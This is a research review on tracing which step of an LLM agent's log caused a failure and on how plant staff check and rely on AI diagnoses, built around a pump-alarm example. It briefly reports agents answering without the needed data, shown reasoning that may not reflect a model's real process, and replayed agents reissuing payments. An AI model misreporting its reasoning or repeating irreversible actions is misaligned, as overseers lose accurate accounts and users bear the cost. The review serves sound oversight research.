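Only one agent works on the pump, so only the step has to be identified. If the record at step 2 had been true, the agent would have kept the strainer on its list of possible causes. If the agent had run a check at step 3, it would have found a high pressure drop and doubted the record. Strictly, steps 4 and 5 also qualify, because naming the strainer or ordering a cleaning would have been correct. C(τ) therefore contains steps 2 to 5, and the earliest is step 2, the false record.

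The definition is vague about how the later steps change. Zhang, Yin and colleagues adjust them "to ensure correctness", so almost any correction can easily save the run. *HPFA* (2026) instead reruns the later steps and picks the earliest step for which some replacement leads to success. An engineer can test that version, but the result depends partly on luck, because the rerun might have succeeded without the correction.

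### Why a manager might still fault step 3

Retrieving the work order was reasonable, because the agent looked in the right place and got what the plant had on file. A manager could argue that maintenance records are often wrong, that the agent could have retrieved the pressure reading with one query, and that an experienced technician would have checked it.

Some newer rules support the manager. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) blames a later step if its job was to catch the earlier mistake and it failed to. The labelling instructions in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) prefer the first step where the agent had enough information to proceed correctly but introduced an error itself. But *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) prefers the earliest source when an error spreads through data, and that rule leads back to the work order.

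Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, define the decisive step as the earliest action after which success is impossible. This definition gives yet another answer for the pump run. If success means stopping the alarm, the run has no decisive step, because someone can still clean the strainer after fitting the bearing. If it also means not buying an unneeded bearing, the decisive step is ordering it.

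The choice affects what the plant fixes:

| Step blamed | What the plant would change | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2, the false record | Technicians must enter a pressure reading before they can close a strainer work order | The agent trusts some other false record, such as one of an oil change |
| 3, the missing check | The agent must compare a record with current readings before it rules out a cause | Planners and technicians still rely on the false record |
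| 5, the order | A person must approve each order for parts | The approver reads the same work order and agrees |

Adding the missing check is probably the best place to start. It protects against any record that a reading can contradict, and changing one agent is easier than changing how everyone keeps records. The weakness it addresses is also common. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to review 95 failed runs of general-purpose agents. In 68 of them, the log contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, but the agents acted on it in only 7 of those. The researchers have not yet had people check the model's annotations.

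A plant that counts agent errors by cause has to apply one rule consistently when choosing which step to blame. If it always blames the earliest step, it will record the pump case as a data problem, and the agent will appear to have done nothing wrong. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends recording an attribution as a claim, along with the plausible alternatives, so that another reviewer can challenge it. The entry for the pump could record that a false belief entered at step 2 and that the agent missed the chance to reject it at step 3.

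### How the methods search a log

The simplest method is to give a language model the whole log and ask it which step went wrong. The log includes how the run ended, but the model often has trouble picking out one step when the log is long.

A second model can also read the log one step at a time and stop at the first mistake it finds. In the pump example, it would probably accept step 2, because nothing about the work order looks wrong, and stop at step 3. But this method may stop at a harmless mistake long before it reaches the one that caused the failure.

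In binary search, the model is asked whether the mistake is in the first or second half of the log, and the half it chooses is divided again until one step is left. This takes at most three questions for the pump. But if the conspicuous bearing order leads the model to choose steps 4 to 6, the search cannot return to steps 2 and 3.

Other methods compare many runs of the same task. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (2025) uses spectrum analysis, a software debugging technique, to find actions that are common in failed runs and rare in successful ones. Suppose an engineer runs the pump diagnosis 20 times. The agent retrieves the false record every time. In 12 runs it skips the pressure check and fails, and in the other 8 it makes the check and succeeds. The method can't identify a cause that is present in every run, so it attributes the failures to step 3 and misses the false record.

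Graph methods draw an arrow from each step to the later steps that used its output, then trace back from the failure, much as a technician would on the pump's causal graph. *AgentEval* (2026) scores each step and by default moves back from each step to the lowest-scoring step that fed it. It found the right step in 72% of cases. In 41% of the cases it got wrong, separate mistakes had come together at one step. Tracing back through a plant's causal graph fails at the same kind of point when the plant has two faults.

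When *AgentEval* identified the wrong step, it was only one step away from the right one 72% of the time. The paper treats these as minor errors because the engineer still ends up near the cause. In the pump example, though, one of two adjacent steps would call for changing how technicians close work orders, and the other for changing the agent.

The most direct method is to replay the run with one step changed. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe SymTrace, which saves every reply an agent gets from its language model and tools. To replay a run, SymTrace restarts the agent, feeds it the saved replies up to the chosen step, makes the change, and lets the agent continue live. For the pump, an engineer would replay steps 1 and 2, give the agent the pressure drop at step 3, and see whether it names the strainer.

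### How often they find the right step

The first large test was Who&When, a 2025 benchmark from Zhang, Yin and colleagues. It has 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems that answer questions, mostly by searching the web and reading files. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the agent and step responsible for each failure. GPT-4o named the right agent 53.5% of the time when it read the whole log. It was best at finding the right step when it read the log one step at a time, but it succeeded only 14.2% of the time. On the shorter runs, it found the right step about 13% of the time when it read the whole log, compared with 19% for random guessing.

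Some of those low scores came from doubtful labels. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 of the runs and considered the label uncertain in 14. GPT-5 matched 53% of the clear labels but 7% of the uncertain ones. In nine of the uncertain cases, the agents had given up on one plan and tried another, and each attempt could contain its own decisive mistake.

A larger successor, Who&When Pro, avoids this problem by starting from successful runs. According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro's developers insert one error into a run and keep the result only if the run then fails. This has produced 12,326 failed runs with known causes. Real failures can have more than one cause, however. In 34 of the 95 runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues studied, a second, independent fault also contributed to the failure.

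Raj, Lee and colleagues argue in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (September 2026) that models settle on a plausible explanation before they have read enough of a long log. Their method, Continual Search, asks the model for an answer four times. After the first answer, each prompt tells it to challenge its conclusion and look for evidence it hasn't read. The table shows scores from 0 to 1 for the first and fourth answers. Log lengths are medians in tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

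| Benchmark | What the model must identify | Log length | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MegaRCA-Mix | Type of the first important error | 286,000 | 0.36 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.61 |
| TRAIL | Place and type of each error | 100,000 | 0.14 → 0.21 | 0.13 → 0.15 |
| TELBench | Earliest harmful passage | 39,000 | 0.18 → 0.24 | 0.09 → 0.15 |
| AgentRx | Critical step | 7,200 | 0.31 → 0.24 | 0.41 → 0.38 |
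| Who&When, shorter runs | Responsible agent and step | 2,400 | 0.52 → 0.44 | 0.37 → 0.35 |

Continual Search improved scores on long logs and lowered them on short ones. With a short log, the model has usually read everything before it first answers, so further prompts mainly lead it to abandon a correct answer. However, each model's improvement on TELBench amounts to only two of the 33 runs, and on MegaRCA-Mix, GPT-5.5 improved just as much when the researchers only asked it to reconsider.

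Combining several independent answers didn't help either. Under a more lenient measure on TRAIL, Opus scored 0.48 with one answer and 0.43 with a majority vote over four answers. A panel of four models also scored 0.43.

For a short diagnosis like the pump's, a plant should probably ask a model once and have an engineer check its answer. Repeated searching makes more sense for an investigation with hundreds of queries. Even then, the best model found the exact passage in only about a quarter of the TELBench runs.

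Accuracy figures also need a baseline. Naagarajan and Streif studied customer-service agents, which mostly failed by giving up. On three of their test sets, a rule that always names the last step was right 67–96% of the time without reading the log. The rule scored well because of how the failures were labelled. In one set of 596 failures, replay confirmed a step that made success impossible in only 66 (11.1%), and the rest were labelled by convention at the point where the agent gave up. Plant operators should therefore ask any vendor what accuracy a rule that always names the first or last step would get on the same test. Some tools do beat this baseline. On the shorter Who&When runs, the best published system scored 52%, compared with 16% for always naming the first step.

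### Whether a successful repair confirms the step

If the agent gets the pump right after an engineer changes step 3, that doesn't prove step 3 was at fault, because the agent might have succeeded without the change. Luan and colleagues collected 536 failed runs on web tasks and repeated them with the model's randomness setting at zero. A complete rerun reproduced the original failure 68% of the time, and a replay up to the failing step did so 81% of the time. They also reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 attempts failed.

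A rerun can succeed even when the original problem remains. In one task, the agents had to work out how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023, but they couldn't find the weather data. In one rerun they answered 30%, which was correct, but reported relying on general historical patterns.

An engineer can check whether a success was due to luck by also replaying the run without the change. Suppose the pump agent finds the strainer in 20% of runs when nothing is changed after step 2. The chance of at least one success in three tries is then 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, so one success after a change would be weak evidence that the change helped. If the agent succeeds in 18 of 20 replays with the pressure reading and 4 of 20 without it, the missing check clearly mattered. The false record could still be a cause, since correcting step 2 might work just as well. Ma and colleagues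 found that several different changes could each make the same failed run succeed. Their replays confirmed or refuted only 30–60% of the suspected causes.

Choosing the step carefully makes repairs more likely. Luan and colleagues fixed 20% of failures by changing a step that showed symptoms of a mistake, but only 4% by changing a random step. Rerunning the whole task up to three times fixed 7%. The comparison with random steps isn't quite fair, because the agent got a hint about the suspected mistake only when the step had symptoms.

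A repair can also work when the diagnosis names the wrong step. In *CUADebug*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 144 failed runs of an agent that operates a desktop computer. Restarting just before the mistake with no diagnosis rescued 13.9% of the runs. A machine's diagnosis rescued 28.5%, nearly as many as a human's (31.9%), although the machine named the same step as the human labellers in at most 29% of cases. Evidently, a rough description of the mistake is often enough for the agent to avoid it.

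Wang, Liao and Wu (2026), in *STAR*, repair agents that diagnose faults in software services, which is closer to the pump agent's job. STAR divides a diagnosis into four stages: collecting evidence, forming hypotheses, analysing causes and writing the report. An audit gives the whole diagnosis a score S, based on checks such as whether causes come before their effects. STAR then tries corrections to each stage in order, reruns the later stages and measures the change in score, ΔS. It blames the earliest stage s for which some correction k raises the score enough:

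s* = min { s : max over k of ΔS(s, k) ≥ δ }

where δ is the smallest improvement that counts.

With GPT-5, STAR raised one agent's share of correct first suggestions from 37.2% to 56.2% on a public benchmark, and from 38.7% to 58.2% on real incidents at an electric power information company. When the researchers planted mistakes in particular stages, STAR identified the right stage in 79–89% of cases. These figures aren't comparable with accuracy on single steps, because guessing among four stages would be right 25% of the time. Another language model helped judge the stage results.

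STAR would probably place both the false record and the missing pressure reading in the evidence stage. Fetching the reading would correct the diagnosis, but plant staff still wouldn't know whether to change the agent or the record-keeping. The audit score is also only a proxy for the truth. If the agent never checks whether the work order is accurate, its diagnosis of a bearing fault can be wrong even if it is fully consistent.

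### What a plant can't replay

A replay is misleading if it mixes old records with new readings. Suppose a technician cleans the strainer, and an engineer then replays the failed diagnosis with the pressure check added. If the agent queries the live sensor, it will find a normal pressure drop, accept the work order as correct and diagnose a bearing fault again. The check would appear useless, although it would have prevented the mistake when the alarm occurred. The agent needs the readings from that time, so the plant must save even those the agent never requested. Replays in software have a similar problem. In one of Luan and colleagues' replays, Wikipedia rejected a request that it had answered in the original run.

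A replayed agent may also repeat its actions. Wang, Wen and colleagues warn that agents restored from a saved state can reissue completed actions, including payments. An engineer who replays the pump diagnosis with the purchasing system connected could accidentally order a second bearing. Replays should run on copies that are not connected to purchasing or plant equipment.

A safe replay can show that the agent would have named the strainer, but it takes a simulator or a real cleaning to show whether the pump would have recovered. Going back to an earlier point in the run may not help much. Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's state to just before the first error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so the agent would probably have repeated it.

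The definition of a decisive error also assumes that one correction is enough. Suppose yesterday's shift report repeats the work order's false claim about the strainer, and the agent reads both documents. If an engineer corrects only one, the agent will still rule out the strainer because of the other. Neither false record is decisive, so the missing check becomes the earliest decisive error. The technician who closed the work order doesn't appear in the analysis, because the log starts with the alarm. A supervisor who approved the bearing without looking at the pressure drop doesn't appear either.

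Finally, many logs record what an agent wrote but not what it was shown. For the pump, such a log would contain the agent's remark that the strainer was cleaned yesterday, but not the work order. A reviewer couldn't tell whether the agent had read a false record or invented the cleaning, and would probably blame the agent. In Chen and colleagues' tests on 220 failed runs, the standard method found the right step 30% of the time with complete logs, but 17% without the agents' inputs and the description of the system. Adding replay to the complete logs raised accuracy only to 33%, so a plant with a limited budget should start by keeping better logs. Some research still discards recorded inputs, as *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) does to make its newer logs match the older ones.

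A failure that no agent caused can also go unnoticed in a log. Wang, Wen and colleagues searched the Who&When logs and found that 26 of the 58 longer runs had crashed when the model provider's content filter rejected a request. In 25 of them, the program running the agents then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The crash occurred in the agent that coordinates the others, but in 21 of those 25 runs the human annotators blamed a different agent.

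Even a complete log leaves out part of what happened, because many commercial models don't show their full reasoning. Raj and colleagues point out that the mistake may occur in the hidden reasoning and show up only in a later step. The reasoning that is shown may also not reflect how the model reached its output.

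## What operators and technicians can check, and what they do with explanations

Operators and technicians don't have time to check everything the agent reports, and they couldn't check some of it even with unlimited time. An operator responding to the pump alarm has minutes and a screen of readings, while a technician has a few hours and a set of tools. An engineer with the execution log and a copy of the agent can spend days on one failed diagnosis.

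### The pump diagnosis, link by link

The agent's diagnosis of the pump rests on six claims. The times below are rough estimates for a plant with a standby pump.

| Claim | How someone on shift could check it | Time | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The strainer is clogged | Read the pressure on both sides of it, then open the housing | A minute, then about an hour | Nothing, once the housing is open |
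| The clog reduced the coolant flow | Compare the two trends and walk the pipe, looking for a half-closed valve | 15 minutes | Whether the coolant pump is also failing |
| The low flow heated the bearing | See whether the flow fell before the temperature rose | 5 minutes | Whether poor lubrication added heat |
| The heat caused the vibration | Watch both readings after the repair | Hours | Before the repair, whether the vibration heated the bearing instead |
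| The strainer accounts for 2.52 of the 3.0 units of vibration | No direct check | – | Whether the fitted equations are right |
| The causal graph leaves out nothing important | No check, only knowledge of the plant | – | Any cause that nobody thought of |

A technician learns more from a check that fails than from one that passes. If the pressure drop is normal, they can reject the diagnosis without knowing anything about causal graphs. Finding a clogged strainer, however, doesn't confirm the rest of the chain.

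Technicians can't read an effect size such as the strainer's 2.52 off a gauge, but they can test it through the repair if the agent predicts every reading beforehand. With a clean strainer and everything else unchanged, the flow should be −0.2, the bearing temperature 0.9 and the vibration 0.48.

Suppose low flow heats the bearing less than the pump's equations assume (a coefficient of 0.6 instead of 0.9), and heat adds more vibration (1.05 instead of 0.7). The two errors cancel out, so the vibration still falls to 0.48, but the bearing temperature falls only to 2.1. A technician who looks only at the vibration would conclude that the model was right. Writing down all the readings takes another minute and reveals the error, as long as nobody replaced the bearing on the same visit and the hall's temperature didn't change.

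A missing arrow is harder to notice because the diagnosis contains nothing about it to compare with a reading. If a dip in the electricity supply slowed both the coolant pump and the hall fans, someone might think of the dip only if they had seen the lights flicker.

In a few minutes, an operator can read the pressure drop and compare the trends, which is enough to check part of the first three claims. Some alarms don't leave time for even these checks. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) simulated a cooling fault at a formaldehyde plant. Only a field worker could repair the fault, and in the meantime the control-room operator had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes. The operator then mostly needs to know which setting to change now, and can leave the cause to the field worker.

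### When a check is worth the effort

People often skip checks that they could make. Vasconcelos et al. (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, explain this as a weighing of costs and benefits. For the pump, a check is worth making if

cost of the check < p × d × L

where p is the chance that the diagnosis is wrong, d is the share of wrong diagnoses that the check would catch, and L is the cost of acting on a wrong one.

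Suppose the agent is wrong one time in four, and acting on a wrong diagnosis loses eight hours of production. If reading the pressure drop takes a minute and catches 60% of wrong diagnoses, it saves an average of 1.2 hours per diagnosis. Comparing the reported chain with the piping drawing takes perhaps 20 minutes. If this comparison catches only 5% of wrong diagnoses, because nearly every suspected cause has a valid path on the drawing, it saves an average of 6 minutes per diagnosis, which is less time than it takes. These figures are made up, and a plant would have to estimate its own.

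Vasconcelos et al. tested the idea on 340 people recruited online. Each person had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Half the participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze, so they could check whether the route crossed a wall. The researchers measured over-reliance as the share of the AI's wrong suggestions that people accepted.

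The highlighted route made no clear difference to over-reliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in the largest mazes, which take a long time to solve unaided. Written directions ("left, up, right") did not reduce it, presumably because they are hard to follow through a maze. In a follow-up, the highlight turned blue wherever a wrong route went through a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit. Paying 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct maze also reduced over-reliance.

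A written causal chain is much like the written directions in the maze experiment, since the reader has to find each variable on a screen and compare the times. Plotting the four trends one above the other, and marking where each left its normal range, would be closer to the highlighted route. But the maze results apply best to claims that a reading can contradict, because every wrong route in the experiment visibly crossed a wall and a false causal chain often has no visible flaw.

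### Tests with factory and control-room staff

The best evidence from a factory comes from a Siemens plant in Zug, Switzerland. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) had 48 workers inspect 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of which showed a defect. All the workers saw a picture of a faultless board and an AI's quality score from 0 to 100. Half of the treatments added a heatmap marking where the AI suspected a defect. The same researchers gave 113 radiologists a similar task with 50 chest X-rays.

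| | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Factory workers: balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| Factory workers: correct AI verdicts followed | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Factory workers: wrong AI verdicts overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Radiologists: balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Radiologists: correct AI verdicts followed | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Radiologists: wrong AI verdicts overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% |

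Balanced accuracy averages the share of faultless items that people passed and the share of faulty items that they caught. The AI alone reached 95.6% on the circuit boards, so workers who saw only its score would have done better to follow the AI. With the heatmap, about three-quarters of the workers beat the AI. Workers spent about five seconds on each image with or without the heatmap.

The heatmap helped factory workers catch the AI's mistakes, but radiologists who saw it overruled slightly fewer of them. A likely reason, which Senoner and colleagues did not test, is that a worker can compare the marked spot with the picture of a faultless board and see that a component is missing, while a radiologist still has to decide what a marked shadow is. The AI's accuracy implies that it was wrong on only about five of the 200 boards and five of the 50 X-rays, so the last row for each group is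 based on few images.

A heatmap shows where to look, which is simpler than explaining why something happened. For the pump, the equivalent would be a report that points the technician to the strainer's pressure gauges. The Siemens result is good evidence that showing people where to look helps, but it can't show whether a chain of causes would help as much.

Control-room studies resemble the operator's job more closely. Amazu and colleagues recruited 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, and compared four set-ups in their simulated plant. The most informative comparison is between two groups of 21 that both had prioritised alarms and on-screen procedures. Only one of the groups also had an AI system that detected the fault early, described its possible consequences and listed the steps needed.

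In the two simpler scenarios, the group with AI support reacted and recovered faster. In the cooling fault, which brought a flood of alarms, this group acknowledged more alarms but did not do clearly better on any other measure. The number of people who failed to bring the fault under control did not differ clearly between the groups in any of the three scenarios.

The AI support gave an earlier warning and a shorter procedure as well as an explanation, so these results don't show whether the explanation helped. The warning alone may account for much of the gain. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) describes a similar panel that named the root cause of a predicted failure before the alarm sounded, which gives operators extra time whether or not they understand the cause. A cleaner test would give all participants the same warning and procedure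 but show the causal chain to only half of them.

*Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues, 2026) describes how industrial staff rated full written diagnoses. Westermo, a Swedish company, tests its network devices every night, and its engineers search the logs by hand when a test fails. Six practitioners, including developers and managers, rated reports that a single agent and a group of cooperating agents wrote about two real failures. They preferred the single agent's report for one failure and the group's for the other.

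The practitioners most valued the evidence section, because it gave them a starting point even if they rejected the proposed cause. They also found the suggested next steps helpful. They thought the agent's reasoning steps read unnaturally and could be hidden at first. They didn't know how to interpret the agent's stated confidence. The reports offered little help with familiar failures, but they might be useful to newer staff or for unusual faults.

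One participant worried about being misled by a wrong report, because if it calls something normal, "then you might not even think about looking there". A wrong time in the evidence section also made the original log entry hard to find, and an incorrect reference like this can waste more of a frontline user's time than a missing one.

In 120 repeated runs, the single agent took about 40 seconds per report and the group of agents about 130. The single agent also reached the same conclusion more often, but it could have been consistently wrong, because Jansson and colleagues had no independently confirmed cause to compare the reports with. The ratings therefore show what six people found useful, which may differ from what would have led them to the right cause. Jansson and colleagues also did not time engineers working without the reports.

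### Better decisions or just more confidence

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. A highlighted route through a maze lets them do this, but a list of the factors that most influenced an AI's prediction of whether someone will reoffend doesn't show whether the prediction is right. On this view, whether the explanation faithfully describes the AI's reasoning is largely irrelevant to the decision.

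Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether they judged that the explanation allowed verification. People and AI together did better than either alone in all five results where they judged that it did, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, showing the AI's answer and its confidence without any explanation had also worked. Fok and Weld made these judgments when the outcomes were already public, which may have influenced some of the borderline cases.

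Making a check easier isn't always enough, however. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged whether AI-generated answers were true. They worked faster when they saw either passages retrieved from the source documents or an AI's explanation, and their overall accuracy didn't fall. But people who saw the explanation, which included a recommended verdict, were worse at spotting wrong answers. Those who saw the passages had to reach their own verdict. For the pump, this suggests showing the flow trend and the work order before any paragraph that names the strainer as the cause.

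An explanation that only makes people agree with the AI more often can still raise average accuracy if the AI is usually right. The radiologists' heatmap seems to have worked this way, since they followed 9.7 percentage points more of the correct verdicts and overruled 6.9 points fewer of the wrong ones. If those changes stayed the same at every level of AI accuracy, the heatmap would raise average accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 42% of the time. ProRCA's first suggestion was right for 44% of the anomalies at Bosch, so at that plant the gain would almost disappear. This calculation counts all errors equally, although overlooking a failing bearing is usually worse than an unnecessary inspection.

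Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested what happens when people can't easily verify an answer. They gave high school graduates an AI's answers to difficult maths, physics and chemistry problems, half of them wrong. Each of five groups had 25 people and saw something different with the answers:

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Explanations rated helpful |
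|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | – |
| The model's raw reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

The paper's abstract describes raw reasoning as persuasive but uninformative, although its results are more favorable. People who saw the raw reasoning accepted more right answers than people who saw no explanation, and no more wrong ones. This is some evidence against the claim that explanations help only when they allow verification. People who saw arguments for and against accepted the fewest wrong answers, but with roughly 100 wrong answers per group, a difference of seven points could easily be chance.

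The last column shows why explanations shouldn't be judged by what people think of them. People rated the one-sided argument highest, yet they accepted the most wrong answers when they saw it. They judged 55.8% of the answers correctly when they found the raw reasoning helpful, and 66.7% when they didn't. A plant that chooses a report format by asking technicians which one they like could easily choose the most misleading one.

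Arguments for and against resemble the counter-evidence that Seegers and colleagues require for each hypothesis about a mining truck. In the pump's diagnosis record, the counter-evidence is the entry about the work order that wrongly shows the strainer as cleaned. This entry also gives the technician a particular gauge to check, which the arguments about exam problems could not do.

Another way to reduce over-reliance is to use cognitive forcing functions, which make people think before they see the AI's advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that these measures cut over-reliance more than explanations did, mainly among people who enjoy mental effort. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) adds that users often found the most effective versions frustrating. According to *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026),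 such measures reduce over-reliance without making people better at telling good advice from bad, so users may just reject more advice, good and bad.

A forcing step could avoid that problem if it were itself a check. For example, the technician could be required to enter the pressure drop from the gauge beside the pump before seeing the diagnosis. That takes a minute, makes the technician look at the machine, and gives the agent a reading that doesn't depend on the plant's database. An operator with ten alarms on the screen would need an exemption.

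The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled many experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports from the same results that the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better.

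*AutoAnalysis* (2026), an update by the same researchers, used AI agents to select and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse by 0.35 than the people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better. The improvement over people alone was larger when the AI gave an explanation. That finding is exploratory, and it could mean either that people checked the advice well or that they simply followed a strong AI more often.

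The update also found better results on both measures when people and AI split the work. A technician who opens the strainer and reports what is inside does a different job from the agent and gives it new information. Rereading the same trends for a second opinion may lower accuracy if the agent is better than the technician at reading them.

### Losing practice

A reliable agent may leave its users less able to catch its errors. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites an experiment in which recruiters with a high-quality AI read applications less carefully, and made worse choices, than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. In another experiment, radiologists who normally got about 80% of mammograms right got only 20–45% right when a supposed AI suggested the wrong answer. Accuracy fell less among more experienced radiologists, but it still fell.

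A similar risk appears in process control. In another experiment on a simulated formaldehyde plant, 48 volunteers, mostly students, worked with or without AI support. Those with support were less frustrated and rated their awareness of the situation about as highly as the others did. But they scored lower when the researchers questioned them during the task to test how well they were following what was happening in the plant.

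These experiments measured attention during a single task, not skill lost over months. *AutoAnalysis* does not establish how working with AI affects learning or skill retention, and none of the industrial tests above followed staff long enough to find out. Skill loss is still a reasonable concern because, as Amazu and colleagues point out, operators who have little to do while automation works suddenly become critical when it fails.

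A plant could have technicians write down their own diagnosis for one alarm in ten, excluding urgent ones, before they see the agent's. This would keep them in practice and show whether their accuracy is slipping. It would also give the plant a record of how often the agent's diagnosis is better than theirs, which would help it decide how much checking to ask for.

### When the user knows something the sensors don't

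Suppose a technician knows that the coolant flow meter has read two units too low since someone refitted it last week. The agent saw a flow of −4.2, but the true value was −2.2. Putting the corrected value into the pump's equations changes the diagnosis:

| Source of the vibration | With the faulty reading | With the corrected reading |
|---|---|---|
| Strainer | 2.52 | 2.52 |
| Hall air | 0.35 | 0.35 |
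| Flow's own noise | 0.126 | −1.134 |
| Bearing temperature's own noise | 0.154 | 1.414 |
| Vibration's own noise | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Total | 3.00 | 3.00 |

The low flow no longer accounts for most of the heat, so the bearing looks suspect. If the bearing had behaved normally, the vibration would have been 1.586, below the alarm limit of 2. The strainer still passes the same test, but the advice to leave the bearing alone is no longer safe. Checking the original report would not have revealed this, because its calculations were correct.

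The technician needs somewhere to enter this fact as a claim about one reading that someone else can test, such as "Flow meter reads two units low since it was refitted." A theory such as "probably the bearing" can steer a language model without adding any evidence. The software should store the claim with a name and a date, rerun the diagnosis and show what changed.

Changing the causal graph requires more caution because one edit affects every later diagnosis. A wrong arrow added by an overconfident technician can do as much harm as one added by an algorithm, and an automatic edit check like CausalTrace's may miss it. A safer procedure is to apply the edit only to the current incident, rerun the diagnosis on past faults with known causes to see whether it improves, and have an engineer approve any permanent change.

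Someone should also tell the technician what happened to the correction. People who report three times that a pipe is missing from the drawings and get no answer will probably stop reporting it, and the agent will lose its best source of information about such omissions.

Bosch's ORCA is an assistant meant to make causal analysis usable by experts in other fields. *ORCA* (Nguyen Xuan, Tagliapietra and colleagues, 2026) describes a choice between fully automatic analysis and analysis that the user guides closely. The abstract highlights real-world use cases but mentions no test with users. A useful test would measure whether people who know a plant well can improve its causal graph, and how often they make it worse.

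### Access, authority and EU law

A technician can check the evidence only if the plant gives them access to it, and a check is of little use to someone who has no authority to act on the result. The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, offers some help, but mainly for systems that it classes as high-risk:

| Part of the AI Act | What it requires for a high-risk system |
|---|---|
| Articles 12 and 26 | The system records events automatically, and the company using it keeps the logs under its control for at least six months |
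| Article 13 | The supplier gives the company instructions for interpreting the output |
| Article 14 | The people overseeing the system can understand its limits, stay alert to over-reliance, override its output and stop it |
| Article 26 | The company assigns oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, and informs workers and their representatives before using the system at work |
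| Article 86 | A person significantly affected by certain decisions can ask for an explanation of the system's role |

Article 14 covers much of what an operator would want, including a warning about over-reliance. But the Act doesn't give the operator a right to read the logs. A plant could keep them for six months on a server that only managers can access.

Most diagnostic agents probably fall outside the Act's high-risk class. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including as a safety component in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component performs a safety function, or endangers people or property if it fails. An agent that advises on when to service a waterworks pump may not qualify, and Annex III doesn't cover a factory's coolant pump. An agent can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated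 product that needs an outside assessment before sale.

Using an agent to manage people may be high-risk even if using it for diagnosis is not. Annex III covers systems that assign tasks based on workers' behaviour or personal traits, or monitor and evaluate their performance. A diagnostic agent could fall under it if the plant also used the agent to assign jobs to technicians based on their past record, or to score them on how often they close work orders without doing the job.

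The right to an explanation under Article 86 belongs to people subject to a decision with legal or similarly serious effects, such as a technician disciplined because of an agent's assessment, so it would not help the operator decide whether to stop the pump. Article 86 also excludes critical-infrastructure uses, so it would not apply to a diagnosis at a power station even if the agent were high-risk.

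These high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026 for the uses in Annex III. The 2026 amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for those uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, following them is voluntary for plants.

The Machinery Regulation (Regulation 2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027. It deals with AI mainly where a machine's own control or safety system depends on it. For machines that learn or act with some autonomy, the manufacturer must make it possible to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe. Software that performs a safety function must also record data on its safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. But these records are meant to show the authorities that the machine complies, and the regulation gives operators no right to see them. An agent that only gives advice from a separate server would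 normally fall outside these rules.

The EU's 1989 framework directive on safety at work protects the operator more directly in an emergency. Employers must ensure that workers who face serious and imminent danger, and can't reach a superior, can take appropriate steps themselves. Employers can't penalise them for doing so unless they acted carelessly. An operator who shuts down a dangerously overheating pump against the agent's advice could rely on this protection.

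For an ordinary pump alarm, the plant has to settle in its own procedures what a technician can check and do. The procedures should let the technician open the readings and work orders behind a diagnosis and put the repair on hold when a gauge contradicts the diagnosis. Otherwise a technician who finds a normal pressure drop may still have to open the strainer because the work order calls for it.
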